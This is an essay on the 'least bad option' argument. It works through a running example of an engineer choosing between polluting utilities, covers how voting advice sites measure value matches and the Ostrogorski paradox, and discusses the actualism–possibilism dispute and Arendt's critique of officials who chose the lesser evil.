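# Choosing the less bad option: when partial agreement with one's values is a reason to act

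## The argument for taking the least bad option

People regularly have to choose among candidates, laws, employers or policies none of which they fully agree with. A familiar argument, the least-bad argument, holds that they should take the option that, though flawed, is better than every alternative. *Lesser of two evils principle* (Mohn, 2025) states its simplest form, that someone who has to choose between two evil actions should choose the less evil one, where "evil" means whatever is most undesirable, usually pain, suffering or death. Most everyday cases are milder. A voter who says that one party "agrees with me more than the others do" applies the same reasoning to options that are disappointing rather than evil.

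The political theorist Hannah Arendt described a strong version of this argument in a 1964 essay on personal responsibility under dictatorship (passage reprinted by the quotation archive WIST, 2021). It holds that people have a duty to choose the lesser of two evils and that refusing to choose at all is irresponsible. The second claim rules out abstaining before anyone has compared it with the other options. Arendt thought the argument had a political weakness: "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil."

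Some of these choices have natural causes, as when a drought leaves too little water for two towns. Many others exist because people behave badly. *Moral Purity and the Lesser Evil* points out that in a world of fully conscientious people, nobody would ever have to decide whether to commit a small wrong as the only way to stop another person's larger one. So a person who takes the least bad option is often choosing among options that other people's conduct has made worse.

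### An engineer and two utilities

Suppose a water engineer has job offers from two utilities and can also turn both down. Utility A releases 20 units of pollution a year into the local river, and utility B releases 50. She would like to work for a utility that keeps the river clean, and neither does. The figures are each utility's current total, and hiring her could change either one a lot, a little or not at all.

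On pollution, A beats B by 30 units. Four judgements about A are separate: that it is better than B, that it is good, that working for it is permitted, and that it deserves approval. People confuse these in ordinary speech, so they can easily go from "A is better than B" to "A is all right", and then to "so I should work for A".

In *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, the philosopher Selim Berker (2022) sorts the vocabulary of value and obligation into three families. "Good", "bad" and "better" are evaluative. "Permitted", "required" and "forbidden" are deontic, meaning they concern what one may or must do. "Merited", "deserved" and "appropriate" belong to the fitting, which concerns the responses that a thing calls for. The judgement that A deserves approval belongs to this last family.

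One option can be better than another without being good. *Detaching Betterness From Value* (Rønnow-Rasmussen, 2023) gives the example of burning one's thumb, which is better than burning one's whole hand but still bad. The comparison with height in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) helps to explain why. We can tell that one woman is taller than another by standing them side by side, but to tell whether she is tall we need a standard, such as the usual height of women in her country. On a natural view, "good" works like "tall". Utility A releases 30 fewer units a year than B whatever other utilities do, but it is a bad utility if most of its size release 5 units and a good one if most release 200.

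There are other ways to set the standard. One proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces to a work of 1919, is that a thing is good when it is better than its negation. For the engineer, working for A would then be good if it is better than not working for A. But not working for A might mean working for B or taking neither job, and the answer could depend on which. A later proposal avoids this by calling a thing good when it is better than something neutral, meaning a state of affairs that is neither better nor worse than its absence. By that test, A might be better than B and still be worse than neutral.

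Permission differs from both "better" and "good", and Berker gives two reasons that apply to the engineer. First, permission does not come in degrees. One thing can be much better than another, but no act is "somewhat forbidden" or "the most permitted" of several, so A's 30-unit lead cannot make working for A 30 units more permissible than working for B. Second, permission depends on what else is available. Suppose a third utility, C, offers the engineer the same pay and releases 2 units. A's own record and its lead over B stay the same, but taking the job at A might no longer be permissible, because she could take a far cleaner one.

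Permission also falls short of requirement. In the traditional scheme set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), every act is obligatory, impermissible or optional, and no act is more than one of these. The permissible acts are the obligatory ones together with the optional ones. So "she may work for A" leaves it open whether she must. (The scheme assumes that nobody can be under an obligation both to do a thing and not to do it, an assumption that cases of dirty hands, in which someone does what is right on the whole and yet commits a real wrong, put under some strain.)

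The remaining question is approval. On Berker's analysis, to call something admirable is to say that admiration fits it, which is stronger than saying we may admire it but weaker than saying we must. A visitor to a rescue centre with thirty lovable cats has no duty to love them all, and an employer has no duty to hire every hirable candidate. The engineer might therefore be permitted, or even required, to work for A, although A's treatment of the river merits no approval. The forgetting that worried Arendt happens when someone who judged an option "less bad than the other" comes, a year or two later, to judge it "good".

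### Reasons, constraints and consequences

Stating the argument properly requires three further ideas. The first is that of a pro tanto reason, a consideration that counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny but will embarrass someone. The humour is a reason to tell it, and the embarrassment is a reason not to. If the embarrassment outweighs the humour, one ought to keep quiet. If neither consideration defeats the other, one may tell the joke, but it is not true that one ought to. For the engineer, A's lower pollution is a pro tanto reason to take A rather than B, and the 20 units A releases are a pro tanto reason against taking A at all. Both reasons still apply whatever she decides. On a simple account, one adds up the reasons for and against each option and compares the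 totals, but philosophers dispute whether reasons always add up so neatly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that normative properties, such as whether an act is right, depend only on consequences. In its best-known form, maximising consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best overall consequences of all those available to the person. The engineer would have to compare the overall outcomes of working for A, working for B, and each of the things she might do if she took neither job. Taking neither job could turn out best, so the view does not necessarily favour A. Satisficing consequentialists require only a result that is good enough.

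Non-consequentialists hold that what is right depends on more than consequences. Many believe in constraints, which are moral rules against certain kinds of acts even when those acts would have better results. In the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) calls Transplant, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient for the organs. Simple consequentialism implies that the surgeon should do so if nothing else is at stake, but a constraint against killing the innocent forbids it. On the most familiar versions of the view, the constraint would forbid the killing even if it were the only way to stop other surgeons from committing several similar killings. Non-consequentialists usually also accept some permissions, so that people may sometimes pursue their own projects or look after their own families when they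 could do more good elsewhere.

Constraints vary in strictness. Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, whatever the stakes. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) report in *Deontological ethics* that other non-consequentialists think constraints always carry weight but can be overridden, especially when nothing else will avert a catastrophe. Suppose that A expects its engineers to sign false discharge reports and B does not. A consequentialist would weigh the effects of the false reports along with the 30 units of pollution. Someone who accepts a constraint against lying would say that the 30 units do not settle the matter, and someone who considers that constraint absolute would say that no amount of pollution could justify signing a false report.

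### The argument in steps

The option set is everything the agent could do in the situation, including abstaining. Theorists of preference normally require the options in such a set to be mutually exclusive, because saying that one prefers a dog to a cat leaves it unclear what one thinks of having both. The engineer cannot hold two full-time jobs, so A and B exclude each other, and "neither" excludes both. But "neither" is imprecise, since it covers both a teaching job and a year of unemployment.

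The person who has to choose can now put the least-bad argument like this:

1. No option fully matches my values.
2. Option A matches them better than any of the others does.
3. These are all the options, and abstaining is one of them.
4. Being better than every alternative makes an option permitted, or even required.
5. Choosing A breaks no constraint, and it does not make me a party to a wrong that A's advantage fails to justify.

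So I should choose A.

The conclusion hardly depends on premise 1, which is included because the case would be easy without it. How strong the conclusion is depends on how premise 4 is read. If being better than the alternatives only makes A permitted, the argument shows that the engineer may choose A, but not that she should. If it makes A required, she must choose A, and the premise is close to maximising consequentialism, at least where "better" means having better consequences. Maximising consequentialists don't need premise 5 as a separate premise, because they will already have given any lie or complicity whatever weight it has in working out which option is best. For everyone else, premise 5 is a further test that A must pass even if it is better than the alternatives.

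The argument also relies on an assumption to get from premise 2 to premise 4. Premise 2 is about what matches the chooser's values, and premise 4 is about what is better, which can also mean better regardless of what any one person wants. The argument assumes that the chooser's values are a sound enough guide to what is better, and a person with cruel values could follow all five steps with a clear conscience.

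Each of premises 2 to 5 can fail. Premise 2 may be false, or it may be unclear whether it is true, if the engineer cares about safe working conditions as well as the river and A is cleaner but more dangerous. Premise 3 fails if she has overlooked an option, such as telling A that she will come only if it cuts its discharge. Premise 4 fails if the best of a bad set of options can still be wrong to take, since A may then be only the least wrong of them. Premise 5 fails if the post at A would require her to sign the false reports, or would make her contribute to harm that 30 fewer units of pollution do not excuse.

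### Choosing, supporting, endorsing and joining

"Going with A" can mean several different acts, which commit a person to different degrees. Suppose that before any job offer arrives, the town polls its residents on which utility they would rather have, and the engineer ticks A. She has only chosen A over B. If she then gives money to a campaign for A to win the town's contract, she is supporting A, which means adding something of her own to its strength or its chances. If she writes to the local paper to say that A looks after the river well, she is endorsing A, which means expressing approval of it rather than merely choosing it over an alternative.

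Taking the job is a form of affiliation, a lasting tie to an institution, such as membership or employment, that gives it one's work or name. Affiliation usually includes support, since the engineer's labour helps A to run, but it doesn't have to include endorsement. She could work at A for twenty years and tell anyone who asked that it pollutes too much, although some of her neighbours might conclude from her working there that A can't be so bad.

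These acts depend on different judgements among the four. To tick A in the poll, the engineer may need to believe little more than that A is better than B. To endorse A sincerely, she has to think it deserves approval, and B's 50 units are irrelevant to that. Affiliation raises another difficulty because it lasts, whereas A's lead of 30 units is specific to the year she signs the contract. If A's discharge later rises to 40 units and B's falls to 25, a resident who ticked A can tick B in the next poll, but the engineer will have to resign to switch.

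## What it means for one option to match one's values better than another

The engineer could compare the two utilities on pollution by subtracting 20 from 50. Premise 2, that one option matches her values better than any other, is harder to check once she cares about several things, because she has to combine the comparisons. A common method is to measure the match as a distance. She gives her own position on each issue a number, places each option on the same scale, and measures the gaps. She then multiplies each gap by a weight for how much the issue matters to her and adds up the results. The option with the smallest total is the closest match.

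Suppose she tries this on two candidates for mayor, A and B. A score of 0 means strongly against and 10 means strongly in favour.

| Issue | Engineer | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher local taxes | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| More public housing | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| A new ring road | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| A lawyer for everyone the police arrest | 9 | 9 | 2 |

A is 3 points off on three issues and exact on the fourth. B is exact on three and 7 points off on the fourth. If all four issues have equal weight, the summed distance is 9 for A and 7 for B, so B is closer. But if she squares each gap before adding, A's total is 27 and B's is 49, and A is closer. (Taking the square root of each total gives the ordinary straight-line distance, about 5.2 against 7, and leaves the order as it was.)

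The engineer's opinions are the same in both calculations. Under the summed rule, each point of disagreement adds 1 to the total, however large the gap already is. Squaring makes large gaps count for more. A gap that grows from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the total, while one that grows from 6 to 7 adds 13. To choose between the rules, she has to decide whether one serious disagreement is worse than several small ones.

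Weighting the issues differently can reverse either result. If the lawyer issue counts double, B's summed distance rises to 14 and A is closer. If it counts half, B's squared total falls to 24.5 and B is closer. A constraint, by contrast, rules out an option regardless of its distance. If she thinks it wrong to help anyone into office who would deny arrested people a lawyer, B is ruled out despite agreeing with her perfectly on taxes, housing and the road.

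### What voting advice applications reveal about the choice of rule

Voting advice applications are websites that make this calculation for elections. The user and the parties or candidates answer the same questionnaire, and the site ranks the parties or candidates by how closely their answers match the user's. Because these sites store the answers, researchers can rerun the calculation under a different rule and see which users would get different advice.

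Louwerse and Rosema (2014), in *The design effects of voting advice applications*, used the answers of millions of Dutch users of StemWijzer, one of the most popular voting advice sites in Europe, to work out what advice they would have received under different spatial models. A spatial model is the map on which a site places voters and parties, which may be a single line from left to right, a plane, or a space with many more dimensions. A majority of users would have received different advice under another model. Changing the map is a larger step than changing only how one measures distance on it, so this result does not isolate the difference between summing and squaring.

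Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, compared the distance rules directly. They used data from Smartvote, a Swiss site with 75 questions that about a fifth of eligible voters consulted in the 2019 and 2023 national elections. Smartvote measures straight-line distance, so it squares the gaps. Changing the rule could shift how often the site recommended a party by up to 105%. Three of the rules they tested performed as follows on the 2023 data:

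| Rule | Voters whose top recommended list came from the party they said they preferred | Average change in a party's recommendations if its candidates all soften their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 41.0% | +207% |
| Summed distance | 41.8% | +46% |
| Number of identical answers | 35.7% | −36% |

The first column gives little reason to prefer summing to squaring. It is also a doubtful test because it relies on voters already knowing which party represents them best. The second column is more useful to someone making a choice. Smartvote scores "no" as 0, "rather no" as 25, "rather yes" as 75 and "yes" as 100. A candidate who moves from "yes" to "rather yes" increases the squared gap by 625 for a voter who said "yes", but reduces it by 4,375 for a voter who said "no". A cautious candidate can therefore look like a good match for many voters by never being far from any of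 them.

The length of the answer scale also affects which party matches a user best. Rosema and Louwerse (2016), in *Response Scales in Voting Advice Applications*, studied a site for the 2014 Dutch local elections on which users answered 25 or 26 statements by moving a slider from 0 to 100. They converted the answers of 7,318 users in three municipalities, and those of the parties, to shorter scales. The top party stayed the same for 89% of users on an 11-point scale, 73% on a 5-point scale and 49% on a 2-point scale. These figures probably understate the effect, because people given a shorter scale may also answer differently.

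In the engineer's case, for example, B matches her answer exactly on three of the four issues on the scale from 0 to 10, and A matches it on one. If the only possible answers are "for" and "against", A agrees with her on all four issues and B still agrees on three.

This reflects a disagreement about what a gap of 3 points means. Rosema and Louwerse illustrate an objection to distance measures with the example of a road. The town will either build the road or not, so scores of 1 and 4 may express the same wish with different strength. The directional theory of voting is based on this view. It uses the product of two positions instead of the difference between them, so being firmly on the same side counts for a lot. With 5 as the midpoint, the engineer's scores become +1, +2, −4 and +4, and A's become +4, +5, −1 and +4. Multiplying the scores on each issue and adding the results gives 34 for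 A and 9 for B, whose total is lower because B is on the other side about lawyers. Distance makes more sense for a tax rate, where each number could stand for a different policy.

Someone also has to decide which issues go on the list. Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009), in *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, simulated 500,000 sets of 36 statements with a random sample of Belgian voters and found that the selection considerably affected the advice. Berdoz and colleagues found that a questionnaire of the 12 questions most favourable to the Green party would raise its recommendations in the canton of St. Gallen by 120%. Near-duplicate questions have a similar effect, since asking the same thing twice doubles its weight. The engineer would make this mistake with her own values if she listed "clean river" and "healthy fish" separately, because she would be counting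 the river twice.

*A normative set of criteria to increase political competence* argues that the sites' developers fail to respect users by fixing the method of comparison in advance, since users may have their own ways of comparing and combining issues. But users who are free to choose a method still need a reason to prefer one, and *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) lists the formal analysis of these methods among its field's open problems.

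If A is at least as close as B on every issue and closer on one that matters, A wins under both summing and squaring, whatever the weights. Otherwise, it is sensible to try several rules. Rosema and Louwerse recommend that sites show a ranked list instead of a single "best match", and their data show why. Users' distances from the parties on the longest scale and on the 5-point scale had a correlation of 0.95, but about a quarter of users got a different top party. The leading parties were probably almost tied for those users, so a small change in the method was enough to reverse their order.

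The option that best matches a person's values may still match them poorly. For many Smartvote users, the best-matching candidate scored below 70 out of 100. Among other changes, Berdoz and colleagues propose rescaling the scores so that each voter's top candidate always counts as a 100% match, because current scores are higher for some parties' voters than for others. They concede that this would change what the score means. It would also present every voter's closest candidate as a perfect match, treating "better" as "good", which is the mistake the engineer had to avoid with utility A.

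Another of their proposals comes close to a constraint. Voters could mark an issue as a deal-breaker, and the site would exclude every candidate who answered it differently. Since a voter with many deal-breakers might have no candidates left, the site could instead rank candidates first by how few deal-breakers they fail and then by distance. This rule is softer than an absolute constraint, which would rule out a candidate who breaks it once even if all the others break it twice.

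### How agreement on most issues can mislead

Many people ignore the distances and ask only which side agrees with them on more issues. When a whole group chooses this way, the result can be strange. Drutman's *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies* retells an example that the political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt published in 1976. Two parties, Red and Black, take opposite positions on three issues, and voters support the party they agree with on more of them.

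| Share of voters | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Red | Black | Black | Black |
| 20% | Black | Red | Black | Black |
| 20% | Black | Black | Red | Black |
| 40% | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| **Majority** | **Red, 60%** | **Red, 60%** | **Red, 60%** | **Black, 60%** |

Black wins with 60% of the vote, although on each issue 60% of voters disagree with it. Rae and Daudt called this the Ostrogorski paradox, after Moisei Ostrogorski, who had blamed various political troubles on mixing several issues in one contest.

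The paradox arises because a vote records which party a person agrees with more, but not by how much. Black's voters agree with it on two of the three issues, while Red's voters agree with Red on all three. Most voters therefore agree more with Black, even though the average voter agrees with Red on 1.8 issues and with Black on only 1.2. A union or a family that wants to pick the option closest to "our values" has to decide whether that means the option most members agree with more or the one with the highest average agreement.

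Counting issues can also mislead an individual voter, who gives every issue the same weight without noticing. A voter in the first row agrees with Black on issues 2 and 3 and with Red on issue 1. If issue 1 matters more to her than the other two together, Red is the better match.

The full paradox, in which the winner holds the minority position on every issue, is rare. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* calculates that with three issues and a large electorate, the paradox's probability never reaches 2%, and with four issues it is nearly zero. A party can more easily win while holding the minority position on one or two issues, so an election victory is still weak evidence that most voters want any particular one of the winner's policies.

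### When the parts depend on one another

All the measures so far score each issue separately and then combine the scores. This fails when the value of one feature depends on whether another is present. Suppose the engineer's ideal, which she values at 10, is a town whose police have strong powers of search and arrest and whose courts are strong enough to check them. A town with neither is worth 5 to her, because its police are weak but can't do much harm. A town with strong police powers but without strong courts is worth 0.

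She has to value the combinations as wholes, because adding up separate features can't give the right scores, however she weights them. Police powers alone have one of the two features of her ideal and the town with neither has none, yet the town with neither is better, by 5 points to 0. If the features simply added up, police powers would be worth −5, since adding them to a town with neither lowers its score from 5 to 0. Strong courts would be worth +10, since adding them to a town that already has the police powers raises its score from 0 to 10. A town with courts alone would then score 5 plus 10, or 15, which is impossible because nothing can be better than her ideal, at 10.

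Economists know this problem from the general theory of second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. An economy reaches its optimum only if several conditions are all met. If one of them can't be met, meeting as many of the others as possible is not necessarily the best course. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* explains that when two or more conditions fail, fixing one may not improve matters, and breaking another might. For example, a monopolist that pollutes a river usually keeps output low to keep prices high, which also limits the pollution. If the government brings in competitors but doesn't limit pollution, output rises and the river may end up dirtier.

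Economists disagree about how much this should worry anyone in practice. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when we can't get the facts needed for a full calculation, the best policy under quite general circumstances is to satisfy the ideal conditions one at a time. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) rejected this, arguing that the effect of any one change varies with its context. The theory of second best removes the guarantee that an option is better because it has more of the right features, but it doesn't imply that partial progress usually makes things worse. The engineer can still ask what each feature would do without the missing ones, which in her example is enough to reveal the danger of police powers without courts.

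### Ranking two flawed options without an ideal

Likeness to an ideal is an unreliable guide, but the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can compare options without an ideal. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world doesn't help one decide whether Kilimanjaro is taller than McKinley. La Vie des idées (2010) quotes Sen on the supposed link between comparing two options and identifying the best one: "There is no analytical connection there at all." Kamm's *Sen on Justice and Rights* reports a similar example, that one can judge a Picasso worse than a Van Gogh without knowing what the perfect picture would be. Sen also accepts that some pairs of options may be left unranked.

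La Vie des idées objects that the mountain analogy makes comparison too easy, because everyone agrees to compare mountains by height, whereas with justice, deciding what to measure is part of the problem. The objection is fair, and it applies to the engineer's two candidates, whose ranking depends on the measure. But it doesn't show that she needs an ideal to rank them. She needs to judge whether one grave disagreement outweighs three small ones, and she can do that without imagining a perfect mayor.

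The case for an ideal is stronger when choices form a sequence. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) argues that comparative thinking about justice does require an ideal theory, and that such thinking has to cover reforms that make a society more just in the long run at the expense of one generation. In an extension of the police example, a town with neither strong police powers nor strong courts is at 5. It can reach 10 only by introducing the police powers first and staying at 0 until the courts are ready. Someone who compares only the next step will always refuse, because 0 is less than 5. Over 30 years, though, staying put yields 150 points, while the reform yields 200 if the courts take 10 years, 150 if they take 15, and 100 if they take 20.

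So a reformer has to look beyond the next step, but it is less clear that she has to know the ideal. She needs to know of some better state, not necessarily the best imaginable, that the town can reach, and roughly how long reaching it will take. Both are hard to find out. Carroll, in *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View*, argues that identifying the target and the way to it is much harder than defenders of this approach suggest. Adding up the years also leaves out who lives through them, since people who spend a decade under unchecked police may not live to benefit from the courts. Sen's argument does hold for a single choice between two fixed options, which is what premise 2 describes.

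### Whether people trade their values off consistently

Premise 2 would be even harder to defend if people had no stable way of balancing their values. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, tested this with a new version of the trolley problem, in which saving several people means sacrificing someone else. In the usual version, one must either sacrifice the person or let the others die. Their version also allowed intermediate options, and they varied how many people had to be sacrificed to save others. Many participants chose a compromise that partly satisfied both of the conflicting values.

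The researchers then checked the answers against the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preferences, a strict test of consistency from economics. Roughly, if someone picks outcome P when Q was available, they must not later pick Q when P was available with something to spare. The axiom also rules out reversals that appear only through a chain of choices, such as picking P over Q, Q over R, and then R over P. People whose choices satisfy the axiom behave as though they had a single ranking of all the outcomes. The participants' judgements satisfied it.

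The compromises also bear on whether to sum or square the shortfalls. Suppose someone has to fall short by 10 points in total on two equally weighty duties. Under the summed rule, the total is 10 however she divides the shortfall. Under the squared rule, the total is 100 if she neglects one duty entirely but only 50 if she falls 5 points short on each, so the even split is better. People who prefer to satisfy each duty in part judge more in line with the squared rule, although other rules would also produce compromises.

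The psychological explanation is in dispute. Guzmán and colleagues hold that the mind has a system for weighing moral values against one another. They say their results contradict an influential dual-process model, in which such judgements come from a contest between emotion and reasoning. After Greene's criticism, *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023) maintained that no version of that model can explain the consistency of people who made compromise judgements. For premise 2, the consistency matters more than its cause, but it is limited as evidence. The dilemma asked people to trade lives against lives, which is simpler than weighing a river against a safe workplace. Someone who gives far too little weight to other people's suffering could also pass the test without a single reversal.

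## Which options count: abstaining, holding out and changing the choice

Even a careful ranking covers only the options on the list. Premise 3 of the least-bad argument is that the list is complete and includes abstaining. Someone with a complete list can still wrongly assume that abstaining has no effects.

### Abstaining as an option

If the engineer turns down both utilities, A and B still release 70 units a year between them. Each will probably hire someone else, who may be better or worse than she is at cutting pollution, and she will spend the year on other work. To compare "neither" with A and B, she has to estimate all of this, just as she has to estimate what she would change at A.

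Aid agencies have faced a much harsher version of the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, drawing on Jennifer Rubenstein's work, describes agencies that brought food and medicine to refugee camps in the Congo. Armed factions exploited the supplies, which helped keep the violence going. Agencies that stayed unintentionally contributed to harm that others inflicted, while those that left abandoned people who were suffering. Someone who accepts constraints may still think it worse to contribute to a harm than to fail to relieve one. That view affects how much weight to give the effects of leaving, but it is not a reason to ignore them.

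There are also several ways to turn A down. The engineer could refuse quietly, refuse and tell the local paper why, or hold out until A commits to releasing 10 units instead of 20. Voters can similarly stay at home, spoil the ballot or vote for a minor party. Some of these acts put pressure on the people who set the options, but staying silent puts almost none on them. If the engineer compares A only with a silent refusal, A may look better than it should.

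### When "there is no alternative" is false

People who say they had no alternative seldom mean it literally. The British government could have refused to bomb German cities in the Second World War, and those who call the bombing necessary mean that refusing would have been worse, a comparison that needs evidence. The political theorist Michael Walzer said that when terrorists plead "last resort", it has "only a notional finality", because they have not actually worked through the other measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he was not as sceptical of governments that make the same plea. One can ask both terrorists and governments what they tried first and what came of it.

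The wording of a choice can also hide an option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives the example of a man who can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home. Suppose that he would kill if he didn't gamble. Gambling is then better than "not gambling", because he would commit murder instead. But "not gambling" also includes going to work, which is the best of the three options and which nothing prevents him from doing.

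Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter accept this comparison. They judge whether someone ought to do a particular act by comparing it with what he would do instead, and what he ought to do at a given time by comparing everything he could do then. So the man ought to gamble rather than not, and he also ought to go to work. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) treats the dispute over which set to use as merely verbal, since everyone agrees that gambling is better than killing and that work is better than gambling. But the wording matters when someone is justifying an act. A manager who says "if I hadn't cut wages, I would have sacked fifty people" may be telling the truth about what he would have done while leaving out a loan he could have taken. Adding an option like the loan can also change what he was permitted to do.

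### What one will do and what one could do

It is harder to know what to say about an option that someone could take but won't. Jackson and Pargetter discussed the standard case in a 1986 paper, adapting an earlier example by Holly Smith. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper that the student will soon present at a job interview. There are three possible outcomes:

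| What Procrastinate does | What happens to the student |
|---|---|
| Agrees, and writes the comments | Gets a first-rate job |
| Declines | Gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job |
| Agrees, and never writes the comments | Gets no job |

Procrastinate is able to write the comments, but if he agrees to, he will freely keep putting them off and never write them. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing would. Possibilists hold that he ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action available to him. Both sides accept that he could agree and then write the comments, but they disagree about whether this should count among his options when he will not follow it through.

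The main objection to possibilism is that doing what it requires now may bring about the worst outcome. Procrastinate would do his duty by saying yes, and the student would end up with no job. Possibilists answer that he has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the comments, and a conditional obligation to decline given that he won't write them. A friend who knows his habits should therefore advise him to decline, even though, strictly speaking, he ought to agree. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, compares this to dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right.

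The main objection to actualism is that it lets people escape obligations by having a bad character. It excuses Procrastinate from helping the student because he is lazy, although a more diligent professor would have to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the extreme case of a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill one person today, even though he could kill nobody on either day. This is the least-bad argument with his own future crime as the worse alternative.

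Jackson and Pargetter's version of actualism softens this objection. They hold that Procrastinate ought to say no, and also that he ought to say yes and then write. He can't do both, which seems to refute their view, but they reply, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to say no only because he wouldn't write after saying yes. If he did say yes and write, that would no longer be true, and he would have had no obligation to say no. Their view requires giving up a principle that most people would take for granted, that anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

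### The reformer who will probably give up

Suppose the engineer wants to join A to clean it up. She could keep pressing its managers for years, but she knows she will probably stop after the first few defeats. Joining and persisting is worth 10, staying out is worth 4, and joining and giving up is worth 0. The last is worth nothing because A would gain a good engineer and a more respectable name without any benefit to the river. If she is certain to give up, an actualist will tell her to stay out. A possibilist will tell her to join and persist, but also that she should stay out if she isn't going to persist.

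In practice, the engineer knows only the probability that she will persist. Yishai Cohen and Travis Timmerman argue in *Probabilism* that no one could know more than this, because there is no fact yet about what a free person will do later. They propose weighing the chance of following through against the stakes. Their method can be used without accepting their view of freedom, since the engineer doesn't know what she will do, whether or not there is already a fact about it. If *q* is the probability that she persists, joining has an expected value of 10*q*, which is more than 4 only if *q* is above 40%.

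The stakes can change that threshold considerably. Cohen and Timmerman imagine a doctor who can cure a patient with two injections, but the first is fatal without the second. If the patient's illness is mild, the doctor should not begin unless she is very likely to finish. If it will kill him tomorrow anyway, she loses little by beginning, so even a small chance of finishing is enough. By the same reasoning, a reformer who is likely to give up has a better case for joining an organization that will soon do something terrible if she stays out than for joining one that would do tolerably well, provided that she would add little to the damage if she joined and failed.

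The engineer may also be able to raise *q*. She could get A to agree in writing to a discharge target before she starts, or tell her friends that she will leave in two years if A misses it. Possibilism has an awkward result here too. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Andy could give money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, but he will give only if he reads Singer. Possibilists have to permit the video games, because he could play them and still give. They would likewise have to permit the engineer to skip the written target as long as she could persist without it. Actualists would require her to get it if she would persist only with it.

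The actualists are right, then, that someone deciding what to do should take into account an honest forecast of her own conduct. If she stays out because she would have given up, she has made the better choice between staying out and joining half-heartedly, but other people can still fault her for being unwilling to persist.

### When the same choice keeps coming back

Each choice so far has been made only once. Suppose instead that a housing official is asked to sign an eviction order every month for ten months. If he signs, one family loses its home. If he refuses, his ministry evicts three families to punish the district. Signing is the lesser evil in any single month, and if he signs every month, ten families lose their homes.

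Suppose that refusing in the first month has a probability *p* of making the ministry abandon the scheme. If it doesn't, he goes back to signing. Refusing loses three homes at once, plus nine more if it fails, so the expected loss is 3 + 9(1 − *p*), or 12 − 9*p*. This is less than 10 only if *p* is greater than 2/9, or about 22%. An official who considers each month separately will never refuse, even if he thinks a refusal has an even chance of ending the scheme.

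The threshold depends heavily on the details:

| Situation | Chance of success that makes refusing better |
|---|---|
| He refuses in month 1 and goes back to signing if that fails | Above 22% |
| He signs for five months and refuses in month 6 | Above 50% |
| The orders grow, so that signing costs one home in month 1, two in month 2, and so on up to ten | Above 4% |
| A failed refusal gets him dismissed, and the ministry evicts three families every month | Above 74% |

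If the orders stay the same, waiting makes refusal less worthwhile because fewer evictions are left to prevent. The last two rows show why people who agree about this month's numbers can still disagree about refusing: one expects the demands to grow, and another expects a harsher successor.

The model doesn't account for who is harmed. In the first month, refusing makes two families lose homes they would have kept, so that nine others might keep theirs. The two families have not agreed to this, and the official keeps his own home throughout. If refusing cost him his salary instead, the loss would be his own and the objection would largely disappear. The calculation also treats signing only as a harm to be weighed against others, so someone who thinks it wrong to sign at all would not accept it as a way of deciding.

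The model also treats *p* as known. In reality the official would be guessing, and a failed refusal would be evidence that he had guessed too high. Much would depend on whether other officials refused with him. The model also assumes that he judges the tenth order as clearly as he judged the first.

### Arendt's criticism and the best reply to it

Arendt denied that last assumption. In her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, she considered the German officials who said after the war that they had stayed in their posts to prevent worse. They claimed that only people on the inside could soften the regime's policies or help anyone, and that those who withdrew had thought only of their own souls.

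She replied that the argument might have made political sense if these officials had tried to overthrow Hitler early on. But the people who used it were usually civil servants, not conspirators, and the regime could not have survived without their expertise. She also thought that the regime deliberately used the argument to accustom officials and the public to evil. The murder of the Jews followed a long series of smaller measures against them. People went along with each one, arguing that refusal would only bring something harsher, until nothing harsher was left to prevent. In terms of the model, the orders grew while the officials kept comparing options one month at a time.

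Arendt defended those who withdrew. She argued that adults who obey a government are supporting it, and that withholding this support would be a powerful weapon if enough people did it. She also accepted real powerlessness as an excuse for taking no responsibility for public affairs.

Luban (2021) gives the best reply in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, which tests her view on two lawyers who stayed. Bernhard Lösener, a Nazi by conviction, helped to draft the Nuremberg Laws of 1935 and fought for clauses that made them apply to fewer people. Helmuth James von Moltke, an opponent of the Nazis, worked for military intelligence and tried to make the army obey international law. The regime executed him in 1945.

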